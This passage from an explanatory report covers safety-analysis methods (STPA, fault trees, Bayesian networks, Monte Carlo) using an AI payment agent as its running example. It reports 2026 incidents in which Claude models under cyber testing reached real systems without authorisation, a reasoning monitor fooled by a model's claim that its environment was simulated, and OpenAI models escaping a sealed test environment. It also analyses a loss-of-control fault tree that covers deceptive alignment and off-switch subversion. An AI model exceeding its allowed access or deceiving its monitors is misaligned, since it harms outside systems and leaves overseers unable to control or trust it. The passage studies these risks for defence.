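Leveson's description of software fits the payment system's payee rule and retry instruction, which do what somebody wrote, but not a language model that misreads an invoice, since nobody intended that. The objection to relying on past records applies to the agent too, but the company can measure the agent again when its mix of invoices changes, which the designers of a new aircraft can't do before its first flight.

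### Experience with AI systems

Qi and colleagues reviewed 31 papers, published between 2015 and 2023, that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, most often autonomous vehicles. Most of the studies examined only the system in operation, although a model's errors may come from its training data or design. Several combined STPA with other methods, such as fault trees in a study of mobile robots, so an analyst who chooses STPA can still do some quantitative analysis.

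Rismani and colleagues applied all four steps to three systems: a linear regression model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning system that doses insulin, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The search for unsafe control actions needed little change, while the other steps needed more.

Drawing the boundary around the model was of limited use because developers could see and control little of what it had learned, so the researchers drew boundaries around data collection, development and use instead. They also found that an AI component can change roles. The sepsis warning is advice if doctors may ignore it, but the warning system is in effect a controller if the hospital requires them to act on it. The payment agent would change roles in the same way if the company told its staff to release whatever the agent had proposed by five o'clock.

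In the final step, the researchers identified a type of loss scenario that they consider specific to AI, in which a system's capabilities change faster than its safeguards because of retraining, an update or wider use. For example, if the payment company upgrades its agent, the new model may make kinds of mistakes that the checker has not handled before.

One result shows why Rismani and colleagues prefer to analyse the whole system. An audit of the sepsis model alone might find its accuracy acceptable, even though a doctor who misunderstands its alarms could still misdiagnose a baby. But the study describes only three analyses, done mainly by its lead author, and gives no rate of missed hazards. None of the systems was an agent based on a language model. Rismani and colleagues also acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst, and suggest that several people do the analysis and compare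 their lists.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, modelled a generic AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. They use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

Carlucci and colleagues considered estimating the risk of loss of control numerically and decided against it. Analysts usually break a threat into steps, give each step a probability and combine the probabilities. For cyberattacks, they have a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of intelligence about real attackers. For loss of control, there is no established list of steps, no catastrophe has yet occurred that could be used to estimate a rate, and tests of how models tend to behave are too immature to supply reliable inputs.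 Carlucci and colleagues also decided against fault trees, partly because they require a clear triggering event and humans might lose control gradually.

The STPA analysis found eight hazards, one of which is that the safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities. One unsafe control action linked to this hazard is ordering the agent to shut down only after it has produced harmful output. The delay may occur because an alert sat in a queue or the company's approval procedure took too long.

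This example also shows that the case against quantification has limits. Nobody can put a credible probability on the whole catastrophe, but a company can measure how long an alert takes to reach someone who can stop the agent, and Carlucci and colleagues recommend reporting that delay. Their reasons against quantification also don't apply to the payment system, which has a short list of steps and a million payments a year from which to measure them.

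### Tests that were not isolated

Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 provide a real case for checking the Boolean approach. All four occurred while Anthropic was testing the hacking abilities of its Claude models in environments built by the same outside partner. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic adds to its released products. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

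Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between the company and its partner, neither of which knew that the connection was open. Carefully checking the connections before the tests, or monitoring the tests live, would have helped to reveal it sooner.

Let i be 1 if the test environment has an open connection, and h be 1 if the model acts against a system outside it. Harm requires both, so φ = ih and the only cut set has two events. But the task was to break into a computer, and the prompts put no limit on where the model could look. A cautious analyst would therefore set h to 1, which leaves φ = i, so a single configuration mistake is enough to cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly acknowledges that the company had been "largely relying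 on a single layer of defense".

The worst-case reading has an advantage here because Anthropic later changed its explanation of the models' behavior. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said the models had believed the systems they reached were part of a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, withdraws that confident claim about belief and finds biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. An analyst who had set h to 1 wouldn't have needed to know which explanation was right, because under both, Anthropic could conclude that the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had held.

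STPA also shows how the mistake went unnoticed. The unsafe control action was starting a test while the connection was open. The testers' process model was wrong, and no feedback corrected it. The prompt then gave the AI models the same false information.

To address these gaps, Anthropic now requires testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, state in the prompt what is off limits, and monitor the model in real time. Testers should also phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions of the environment that may turn out to be false. With these controls, harm would require several failures instead of one, though those failures may share a cause. For example, a new monitor that Anthropic tried, which reviews a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed one incident because it accepted the model's reasoning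 that the environment was simulated.

This is easier to see in hindsight. An analyst who had recorded "the environment is isolated" as a fact, as both companies apparently believed it was, would have set i to 0 and found no hazard. The method helps only if the analyst lists isolation as an assumption that may be false. Even then, listing only "misconfigured" as the way it could fail would have been incomplete. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw, which checking the settings would not have caught.

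Numerical probabilities might also have misled the testers. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, produced the three incidents then known. That rate might look negligible to someone planning a single run, but not to a company running this many tests.

### Ranking hazards when everything may fail

The main objection to Boolean models is that an AI component can produce almost any output. The formula that turns a language model's scores into token probabilities never yields exactly zero, so any text has some chance of appearing unless the decoding software discards unlikely tokens. That includes an instruction to pay a company's entire balance to a stranger. If "may fail" covers every such output, nearly every hazard is reachable and the analyst has no basis for ranking them. An agent that is wrong once in ten payments gets the same Boolean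 model as one that is wrong once in a thousand.

Guards written in ordinary code limit the damage from this objection. Setting a and b to 1, as if the agent and the checker always failed, gives

φ(1, 1, c, d) = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − d)

so a wrong payment goes out whenever C or D occurs. Everything now depends on the payee rule and the payee record, both of which engineers can inspect. They could also add a fixed limit of $50,000 a day. If the code that enforces it is correct, the agent can't empty the account, whatever text it produces.

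But on a strict worst-case view, the company might as well switch the checker off, even though it catches 19 in 20 planted errors. The approach also helps little where no simple rule exists. A fixed limit stops a huge payment, but someone or something has to read an invoice to decide whether $4,300 is the right amount.

Leveson concedes in a 2019 paper that worst-case analysis rates every event as severe when consequences are uncertain. She proposes ranking hazards by severity and by the strength of the available controls. The strongest controls eliminate a cause by design, followed by those that make the cause less common, those that detect it and limit the harm, and those that rely only on training and procedures. For a NASA study of future crewed missions, which had no relevant history, Leveson's team had experts score how well each hazard could be mitigated, then used the scores instead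 of likelihoods to rank hundreds of possible designs.

This produces a usable order early in a project, but it still depends on likelihood indirectly because it assumes, as Leveson acknowledges, that stronger controls make a hazard less likely. The categories are also coarse. A checker that misses one error in twenty and another that misses half both belong in "detect and limit". Leveson allows for finer scores within a category, but somebody would have to measure or guess the checkers' miss rates to assign them.

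Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their hazards because, they argue, estimates made from public information would look more reliable than they are. They leave the ranking to developers who have incident histories and monitoring records. Their argument supports waiting for data, not doing without probabilities. The payment company doesn't have to wait, because it has its own payment history and a count of the planted errors that its checker missed.

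## Fault trees

An analyst can put such counts into a fault tree, which keeps the logic of a Boolean model and attaches a probability to each basic event (a failure the analyst doesn't break down further). Ruijters and Stoelinga write in *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey of more than 150 papers, that engineers at Bell Labs introduced the method in the 1960s to study a ballistic missile. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) write in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that an early estimate of the chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back was so low that it discouraged NASA from using numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

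### Gates and their formulas

The unwanted event at the head of a fault tree is called the top event, and each gate shows how the events below it combine to produce the one above it.

| Gate | The event above occurs when | Probability if the inputs are independent |
|---|---|---|
| AND | all the inputs occur | p_1 × p_2 × … × p_N |
| OR | at least one input occurs | 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_N) |
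| K-of-N voting | at least K of the N inputs occur | Σ_{i=K}^{N} C(N, i) p^i (1 − p)^(N−i), if each input has probability p |

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of N. Suppose the payment company replaces its single checker with three model calls and holds a payment if at least two of them flag it. A wrong payment then gets through if at least two calls miss it. With a miss rate of 0.05 each, the voting formula gives 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, so about one wrong payment in 138 gets through instead of one in 20.

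Events are independent if the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of another. Without independence, the probability of A and B together is P(A) times the probability of B given A. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that this can be much larger than P(A) times P(B). If B occurs whenever A does, the probability of both is P(A). So if three calls always miss the same payments, the probability that all three miss a payment is 0.05, the same as for one call.

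### The payment system as a tree

The top event is that the system sends a wrong payment. Below it is an OR gate with two inputs: event D, the error in the payee record, and an AND gate that joins A, B and C, the failures of the agent, the checker and the rule. If the failures are independent, the AND gate gives

0.001 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.000005

and the OR gate gives

1 − (1 − 0.000005)(1 − 0.000001) = 0.000005999995

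At a million payments a year, the company should expect about six wrong ones, five from the AI path and one from the payee record.

Most analysts would simply have added the two figures. This shortcut, the rare-event approximation, takes the probability of the top event as the sum over the minimal cut sets M_i:

P(top) ≈ Σ_i P(M_i)

Here the sum is 0.000006, which is too high by five in a trillion because it double-counts any payment that goes wrong in both ways. The sum always errs on the high side, so the approximation is cautious as long as the probabilities of the cut sets are correct. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider it accurate when the basic events have probabilities below about 0.1.

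Adding the probabilities of cut sets overestimates the probability of system failure when failures are more frequent. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of ten independent cut sets with a probability of 0.1 each, where the sum is 1 but the true probability is 0.65. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) has a small fault tree for a drone that hits a person because of a damaged rotor (0.7), a miscalculation (0.2) or lost messages (0.5). Adding these gives 1.4, which can't be a probability, while the OR formula gives 0.88.

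Another mistake, treating one event as two independent events, can make the result too low. Suppose the checker also looks up account numbers in the payee record, so that an error there defeats both the checker and the rule. An analyst might enter the record error under both and then multiply the probabilities gate by gate up the tree, as if the error had to happen twice. Ruijters and Stoelinga illustrate this with an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event, which has probability 0.1. The right answer is 0.1, but multiplying gives 0.01.

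The remedy is to simplify the logic before putting in numbers, since "D and D" is the same as D. Software does this by finding the minimal cut sets or by building a binary decision diagram, which divides the possibilities into cases that can't overlap. For the payment system, the cases are that D occurs, or that D doesn't occur and A, B and C all do. Their probabilities add exactly: 0.000001 + 0.999999 × 0.000005 = 0.000005999995.

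### Which event matters most

Importance measures rank the basic events by their effect on the result. Andrews and Lunt, in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, a university course, cover two for single components, Birnbaum's and the Fussell-Vesely measure. Analysts construct the latter from minimal cut sets, as PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance*, a page of software documentation, explains. In its usual form it is the share of the top event's probability that comes from cut sets containing the event X:

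FV(X) = Σ_{M_i containing X} P(M_i) / P(top)

For A, B and C this is 0.000005 / 0.000006, or five sixths, and for D it is one sixth, so the AI path accounts for five sixths of the risk. Ruijters and Stoelinga recommend starting improvements with small cut sets because they are usually more likely, but here the company would then start with the payee record, which accounts for only one sixth of the risk.

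The measure gives A, B and C the same value because they always appear together. Halving the probability of any one of them would prevent 2.5 wrong payments a year, while halving D's probability would prevent 0.5. The company would have to choose among A, B and C by cost. Tightening the rule in ordinary code is probably cheaper than making the agent twice as accurate.

### A budget for missed runway signs

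For some years, researchers have proposed including the error rates of learned components in such calculations. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, suggested that engineers take an upper bound on a classifier's error, use it to calculate the probability of a hazard, and compare the result with the tolerable rate. They reserve "failure" for a component that stops working altogether and call a wrong answer an "error". Either can be a basic event in a fault tree.

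*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) starts with a safety target for a whole system, such as an underwater vehicle, and uses a fault tree to divide that target into requirements for the system's parts. It measures a classifier's reliability as the probability of misclassifying a random input.

Pai works through a calculation of this second kind in detail for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The pilot's lookout remains the main safeguard. A camera sends images to a neural network, which reports whether each one shows the sign. Further software confirms a sign if the network has detected it in at least 6 of 12 images, in any order. The number 12 depends on how often the network reports and how long it has to detect a sign from 85 metres away and still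 leave the aircraft room to stop from 30 knots.

Pai follows aviation practice in leaving ordinary software errors out of the tree, but departs from it by including the learned component's poor performance as a basic event with a probability. He also corrects an earlier tree for the same system, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. An alert can be missing even when all the equipment is working, if the network fails to detect the sign.

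The earlier assessment allowed the component 0.0004 missed signs per flight, which assumptions about the length of a flight and the number of signs reduced to 0.0002 per taxi operation. Pai turns this budget into a requirement for single images. Six detections are enough, so the system misses the sign only if the network misses it in at least 7 of the 12 images. If m is the chance of a miss in one image and the images are independent, this is a 7-of-12 voting gate:

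P(missed sign) = Σ_{i=7}^{12} C(12, i) m^i (1 − m)^(12−i)

The result reaches the limit of 0.0002 when m is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement for m at 0.1 to leave a margin. At that value the formula gives about 0.00005, a quarter of the limit, so a network that misses one image in ten could be part of a system that misses one sign in 20,000.

The choice of formula affects the result. The earlier assessment used the Poisson distribution instead, and allowed a miss probability of 0.19 with five detections required. With those figures, the voting formula gives about 0.0004, which is twice the budget.

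Pai then asks how many test images it takes to measure m well enough. He uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average over a sample can stray from the true value:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and the true miss probability, and δ is the acceptable chance of a larger gap. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the difference between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001. With these values, the network must be tested on 26,393 images. If it misses a tenth of them, its true miss probability is very likely below 0.112, which is within the 0.124 that the budget allows.

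Halving ε would quadruple the number of images. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded quantity, so it calls for more data than this case needs. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative, and with a miss probability near 0.1 it would require only about 6,800 images. Either way, the images must be independent of one another and representative of real taxiing, so twelve frames of one sign taken moments apart provide much less information than twelve images of different signs.

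### Independence in the requirement and in the test

The voting formula has the same problem. The 12 images come from one camera approaching one sign, in the same light and weather, so if the network misses the sign in one image, it will probably miss it in the next. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent.

Pai keeps the assumption anyway, but only for setting the requirement. At that stage, engineers need a target for the network that fits the budget, and they can calculate one with the voting formula. Pai says that they must test whether the finished system stays within the budget using data in which the images are related as they would be in use.

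As an extreme example, suppose the network misses one sign in ten in all 12 images and detects all the others in every image. The network meets the required miss probability of 0.1 per image, but the system's failure probability is also 0.1, which is 500 times the budget of 0.0002.

Much milder dependence is also enough to push the system over budget. Suppose low sun hides the sign completely on one approach in 100, and on the other 99 the network has an independent 9% chance of missing the sign in each image. The average miss rate per image is 0.099, which meets the requirement, but the system misses slightly more than one sign in 100, about 50 times the budget.

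Pai argues that random behaviour lies between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, and calls his requirements the tolerable worst case. That label is too generous for the figure of 0.1, because related misses can be far worse than random ones. The argument holds only because he also requires, over the whole sequence, that the system miss fewer than 0.0002 of signs per taxi operation. Engineers have to test this requirement on complete approaches to signs, however many separate images they have. Pai also leaves false alarms on single images for later work, and says the current requirements are too optimistic without them.

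### Outputs that are partly wrong

In a standard fault tree, an event either occurs or doesn't. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025) argues that this fits AI models badly because their failures appear as statistical deviations, not as a switch from working to broken. The payment agent has the same problem, since a payment that is two cents too high and one that is $40,000 too high both count as event A. Six wrong payments a year could therefore cost the company almost nothing or a great deal.

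An analyst can deal with this by splitting the event, for example into errors below and above $100. Each part gets its own probability and its own miss rate for the checker, which may well detect large errors more easily. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe an extension that allows components to have several states, such as a valve stuck open or stuck closed, and converts the tree into a Bayesian network. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) notes that Bayesian networks generalise fault trees, so the conversion loses nothing.

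Graded outputs require more conditional probabilities than binary ones. A gate with three two-state inputs needs a conditional probability table with eight rows, while a gate with three four-state inputs needs 64. The analysis is larger but still possible, provided the company can say how large an error it will accept.

Pitale and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, also object that nobody can trace cause and effect through a model's millions of parameters. But an analyst has to trace causes only as far as the basic events, and the failure of the whole model can be one of them, with its own probability, as in Pai's tree. However, a tree that treats the model as a single event doesn't show how to improve the model.

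Pitale and colleagues apply their own method to a self-driving system that goes directly from camera images to a planned path. A conventional tree would show the system as one event, but they divide it into stages that can each go wrong, such as predicting how other vehicles will move. This requires detailed knowledge of the model's architecture, which the payment company is unlikely to have if it rents its model from a supplier.

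The revised fault tree adds two safeguards. One rejects plans when the model is uncertain or the scene is unfamiliar, and the other rejects plans that break rules or the laws of physics. Failures that could previously cause harm on their own now do so only in combination with another failure.

There is little evidence that this works. Experts scored each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the scores. For imaginary obstacles in a compressed version of the model, the product fell from 252 (9 × 7 × 4) to 63 only because the experts lowered the detection score from 4 to 1. The product isn't a probability, so this drop doesn't mean that harm becomes four times rarer. Pitale and colleagues report no tests of how often the safeguards miss an error. A monitor that relies on the model's uncertainty may well miss errors that the model makes with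 high confidence.

### Order, timing and feedback

A standard tree also ignores the order of events. Suppose the payment company adds a monitor that stops suspicious payments, and the monitor crashes at noon. Only wrong payments proposed after noon can get past it, but an AND gate also counts those from the morning. If the crash and a wrong payment are each equally likely to occur at any time of day, and nobody restarts the monitor before evening, the gate gives twice the true risk.

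Dynamic fault trees have gates that depend on the order or timing of events. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* describes a priority-AND gate, which triggers only if its inputs occur in a set order, and a simultaneous-AND gate, which needs them all at the same time. To calculate the result, analysts often convert the tree into a Markov model, which lists every state the system can be in and the rates of moving between them. The number of states grows quickly, and ten components that each either work or don't have 1,024 combined states.

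Behaviour that changes over time is harder to represent. Pitale and colleagues point out that an AI model's behaviour depends on the inputs it has already received. If an agent makes few mistakes early in a long session and many near the end, no single failure probability is right for both periods. The analyst can use an average, which hides the higher failure rate near the end, or treat early and late payments as separate cases.

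Feedback is hard to represent in a fault tree because the tree can't contain loops, which would let an event be among its own causes. If the payment agent keeps notes, for example, it may record a payment to a wrong account number as normal, which would make that number look more trustworthy next time.

The handbook by Stamatelatos and colleagues includes guidance on cutting such loops. Here the analyst could draw a tree for one month and make "the notes are wrong at the start of the month" a basic event. But the probability of that event depends on earlier months. If the notes for one supplier in 1,000 go wrong each month and nobody corrects them, about 12 in 1,000 are wrong after a year, an increase that a tree for the first month would not show.

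Hazards that involve no component failure are easier to include in a fault tree than its critics sometimes suggest. An analyst who starts from "the company pays money it doesn't owe" can add a basic event for an invoice that arrives twice, on a branch that bypasses the checker and the rule. If one invoice in 100,000 were a duplicate of this kind and the agent always proposed paying it, the company would make ten wrong payments a year in addition to the six already in the tree. An analyst who builds the tree from a list of components and their failure rates is unlikely to think of this event.

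### Digital controls in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers met many of these difficulties when plants replaced analogue controls with digital ones. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) summarises earlier studies for the US nuclear regulator. These studies found that conventional fault trees deal poorly with software, timing and dependencies between digital parts. One of them used Markov methods to model a reactor's digital feedwater controller. The model captured some of the controller's behaviour, but its size and the shortage of data on software failures limited its use.

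Liu and colleagues then looked for the missing data in two collections of American records. Of 1,580 reports of safety-significant events from 2016 to 2023, 43 involved failures of digital controls, 23 in hardware and 20 in software. Those failures caused 19 unexpected reactor shutdowns. A broader industry database for 1997 to 2023 contained 636 events that probably involved digital controls. The cause was unknown in 88.5% of the hardware events and 61.2% of the software events.

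Even a complete list of failures wouldn't have been enough to calculate a failure probability, because engineers have to divide the number of failures by the number of times the equipment had to work or by its hours of operation. The records didn't consistently give either figure or the number of devices in use. Liu and colleagues conclude that engineers can use the data to identify which failures belong in a fault tree, such as a frozen processor or an incorrect output, but not yet to routinely estimate their probabilities.

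The payment company, by contrast, knows exactly how many payments it made, but learns of a wrong one only if a supplier, an auditor or a member of staff notices it. The expected number of wrong payments from the AI path, calculated from the fault tree, is five a year, but the company's accounts could easily show only two.

Liu and colleagues also separate two kinds of shared failure that analysts tend to treat alike. The first is the usual common-cause failure, in which the same software fault disables several redundant controllers at once. The second is a single digital fault that disrupts several different parts of the plant. They recommend drawing this second kind of dependence explicitly in the model instead of covering it with a general allowance for shared causes. A payment company could likewise draw a server outage that both stops the checker and delays the bank's confirmations.

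### A fault tree for losing control of AI

Some top events have no operating records. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want developers of advanced AI to map the scenarios that lead from hazards to harms and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. They include fault trees among the classical methods that could be adapted for this, but find that existing work is fragmented.

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026) attempts a full fault-tree calculation. It estimates a 12.8% probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. The tree has six threats, each with two or three barriers against it. The threats include power seeking, subversion of the off-switch and deceptive alignment, in which an AI hides its real goals until it can act on them.

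The arithmetic is similar to the payment system's. For deceptive alignment, the threat has a probability of 0.2 and its three barriers fail with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45, so the path contributes 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.027. The most likely values for all six paths add up to 0.124.

The multiplication assumes that the barriers fail independently, which is hard to defend here. The three barriers against deceptive alignment are training the AI to accept correction, monitoring it and general alignment techniques. An AI that can deceive the people responsible for one of these can probably deceive those responsible for the others. If the barriers on each path failed together as often as their separate probabilities allow, deceptive alignment would contribute 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09, and the six paths would add up to about 0.38, three times the original total, with no change to any single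 input.

Adding the paths is also questionable, because it treats the threats as separate alternatives. An AI that seeks power might well hide its goals and disable its off-switch. These would be steps in one scenario, but the sum counts it three times. This error raises the total, while the assumption of independent barriers lowers it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

The inputs are also weak, because many are numbers the analysts inferred from texts that don't state them. For instance, the 0.6 for containment failure rests partly on role-playing games in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another to release it. The analysts find it somewhat reassuring that their result agrees with expert estimates of AI risk, but they used several of those estimates to choose the inputs, so some agreement was to be expected.

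The narrow 90% interval is misleading because it rests on the assumption that errors in the inputs are unrelated and so mostly cancel out. When the analysts set all six threat probabilities to the low ends of their ranges, the result fell to about 8.2%, and at the high ends it rose to about 17.9%. Both figures lie well outside the interval.

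## Passing probabilities and uncertainty through a system

The interval in the loss-of-control study was too narrow because its analysts treated errors in different inputs as unrelated. Probabilistic risk propagation can represent relations between these errors if the analyst specifies them. It also replaces single figures with distributions, allows variables with more than two states, and lets one variable's probabilities depend on another's.

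### Event trees

Unlike a fault tree, an event tree works forward from an initiating event. It splits at each safeguard into one branch for success and one for failure. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree to the US nuclear regulator's Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

In the payment system, the initiating event is a wrong proposal from the agent, which happens about 1,000 times a year. Suppose the company recovers the money from three in five of the wrong payments that go out. The tree uses the earlier figures for the checker and the rule, and has four outcomes.

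| Checker | Payee rule | Afterwards | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the payment | Not reached | No money leaves | 950 |
| Passes it | Blocks it | No money leaves | 45 |
| Passes it | Fails to block it | Company recovers the money | 3 |
| Passes it | Fails to block it | Company loses the money | 2 |

The probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities along its path, each conditional on the branches before it. The 0.1 for the rule therefore has to be its failure rate on payments the checker has passed, which may differ from its rate on all wrong payments. A second, shorter tree starts from an error in the payee record.

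An event tree also shows consequences that a fault tree for wrong payments leaves out. Here, staff have to redo 995 stopped payments a year, and some of those bills may be paid late. But an event tree can grow quickly, because each added safeguard can double the number of paths.

### The payment system as a Bayesian network

In a Bayesian network, arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its direct causes' states. To find the probability of a particular state for every variable at once, the analyst multiplies the matching entry from each table.

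Suppose one invoice in ten is hard to read. Difficulty affects both the agent and the checker, so arrows run from the invoice to each. The agent's proposal has three states because the payee rule can block only some kinds of error. The figures are again invented.

| Invoice | Share | Proposal is right | Wrong, rule can block it | Wrong, rule can't block it | Checker passes an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
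| Clear | 0.9 | 0.9995 | 0.00045 | 0.00005 | 0.03 |
| Hard | 0.1 | 0.9945 | 0.00495 | 0.00055 | 0.23 |

The payee record is wrong with probability 0.000001, whatever the invoice. If i is the invoice, p the proposal, k the checker's result and r the record, then

P(i, p, k, r) = P(i) × P(p | i) × P(k | i) × P(r)

where P(p | i) means the probability of p given i. The payment needs no probabilities of its own. It is wrong if the record is wrong, or if the proposal has an error that the rule can't block and the checker passes it.

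The averages are the same as in the fault tree. The agent is wrong on 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.0055 = 0.001 of invoices, the checker passes 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.23 = 0.05 of errors planted in invoices chosen at random, and the rule can't block one error in ten. But the AI path now has a probability of

0.9 × 0.00005 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.00055 × 0.23 = 0.000014

or 14 wrong payments a year, compared with five in the fault tree. With the one from the payee record, the total rises from six to 15. The invoices that mislead the agent also tend to mislead the checker, which the fault tree ignored by multiplying the two averages.

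The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. Of the 15 wrong payments, about 12.65 come from the AI path on hard invoices and 0.1 from record errors on hard invoices. So there is an 85% chance that a wrong payment started with a hard invoice, although only 10% of invoices are hard. If the company sent hard invoices to a clerk who caught all the agent's errors on them, about 2.4 wrong payments a year would remain.

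A change in the mix of invoices affects only one table. If the share of hard invoices doubles to 0.2, the same calculation gives 26.5 wrong payments from the AI path, without new measurements of the agent or the checker.

This model requires more evidence than the fault tree because the company must estimate eight numbers instead of four. If staff plant 1,000 errors at random, only about 100 will be in hard invoices, so they should plant more errors in those. They can also run the same invoices through the checker again with one condition changed, such as a clean scan instead of a smudged one. The two miss rates are conditional probabilities, and their difference measures the effect of the smudge because everything else is the same.

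Like a fault tree, a Bayesian network can't contain loops. Analysts can get round this by including a separate copy of each variable for each month, so that the agent's notes in March affect its proposals in April, but this makes the model much larger.

### Chance and uncertainty about a probability

Even if the company knew every entry in these tables exactly, the number of wrong payments would vary from year to year. The expected number is 15, and if the errors occur independently, the actual count will be between 9 and 22 in more than nine years out of ten. Analysts call this variation aleatory uncertainty, and further tests of the checker won't reduce it.

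The company also doesn't know the entries exactly. The 0.23 for hard invoices might come from a test in which the checker passed 23 of 100 planted errors, and another 100 errors might give 0.18 or 0.29. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and a larger test does reduce it.

Monte Carlo sampling carries uncertainty about the probabilities through the model. The analyst first chooses a distribution for each uncertain probability, often a beta distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters that act like counts. With parameters of 23 for misses and 77 for catches, the distribution has an average of 0.23 and 90% of its weight between about 0.16 and 0.30.

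The computer then repeats three operations:

1. It draws a miss rate from the distribution.
2. It puts that rate into the network and calculates the expected number of wrong payments.
3. It stores the result and starts again.

The agent makes 55 errors a year on hard invoices that the rule can't block, and the other routes contribute 2.35 wrong payments. If b is the miss rate on hard invoices, the expected number of wrong payments a year is 2.35 + 55b. A draw of 0.19 for b gives 12.8 wrong payments, and a draw of 0.27 gives 17.2. After 10,000 draws, the analyst sorts the results and discards the lowest 500 and highest 500. The remaining results range from about 11 to 19.

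That range is for the yearly average, not next year's count. To forecast the count, the computer has to simulate a year of payments for each miss rate it draws, which widens the range to about 8 to 23. If the company plants 1,000 errors in hard invoices instead of 100 and finds the same miss rate, the range for the average narrows to about 14 to 16. The forecast for next year hardly changes, because most of its width comes from chance.

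The analyst could do all this by formula if only one number were uncertain. Sampling becomes useful when many probabilities are uncertain, because the computer can draw values for all of them at once and needs no formula for the result.

### From benchmark scores to expected losses

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine these techniques to estimate how much harm people could do with the help of AI. They worked at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, and published the method in December 2025. Their risk equation for misuse has four factors:

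expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected annual damage is $20 million. If AI brings in 50 more groups and doubles the chance of success, the expected damage rises to $60 million. In this method, such an increase is called uplift.

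The first of its six steps is to choose scenarios, each a combination of attacker, target and type of attack. In cybersecurity, existing classifications give 560 combinations, and the analysts discard most of them as unrealistic or historically rare. The second step breaks each remaining scenario into stages that an expert can estimate. The third uses incident reports, case studies and a specialist's review to set a baseline for attackers who get no useful help from AI.

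The fourth step is to select benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks for AI models) and rank their tasks by difficulty. In the fifth step, experts estimate how each factor would change if a given task were the hardest that an AI model could solve reliably, meaning more than nine times in ten. For each factor and each of about five tasks, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the true value lies in the range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again, but do not have to agree.

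The sixth step is a Monte Carlo calculation through a Bayesian network. The analysts fit a beta distribution to each probability and a related distribution, PERT, to each quantity. If a stage requires several techniques to all succeed, they multiply the probabilities (an AND gate). If any one technique is enough and the attacker can try them all, the analysts use the OR-gate formula. A third gate, CHOICE, covers cases where trying one technique rules out the others, perhaps because a failed attempt would alert the victim. The stage's chance of success is then the average of the techniques' chances, weighted by how often attackers choose each one.

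In each run, the computer takes every factor from the same expert, which preserves one important form of dependence. Suppose an attack has three stages, and a pessimistic expert gives each a 0.6 chance of success while an optimistic expert gives each 0.2. Their overall probabilities are 0.216 and 0.008, which average 0.112. If the analysts instead averaged the experts' estimates at each stage, they would get 0.4 per stage and only 0.064 overall.

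The calculation produces a distribution for average yearly damage and doesn't simulate individual years. Murray and colleagues say that all its randomness reflects uncertainty about the parameters, but they also present the method as a way to state the probability that yearly damage will exceed some amount. A distribution for the average can't support that claim by itself. For example, an attack that costs $1 billion and happens on average once in ten years has an average cost of $100 million a year, but the cost in any one year is usually zero and sometimes $1 billion. Murray and colleagues describe a second sampling loop that would separate uncertainty about the parameters from random variation between years, but they leave it out to keep the model simple.

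### Nine models of cyber misuse

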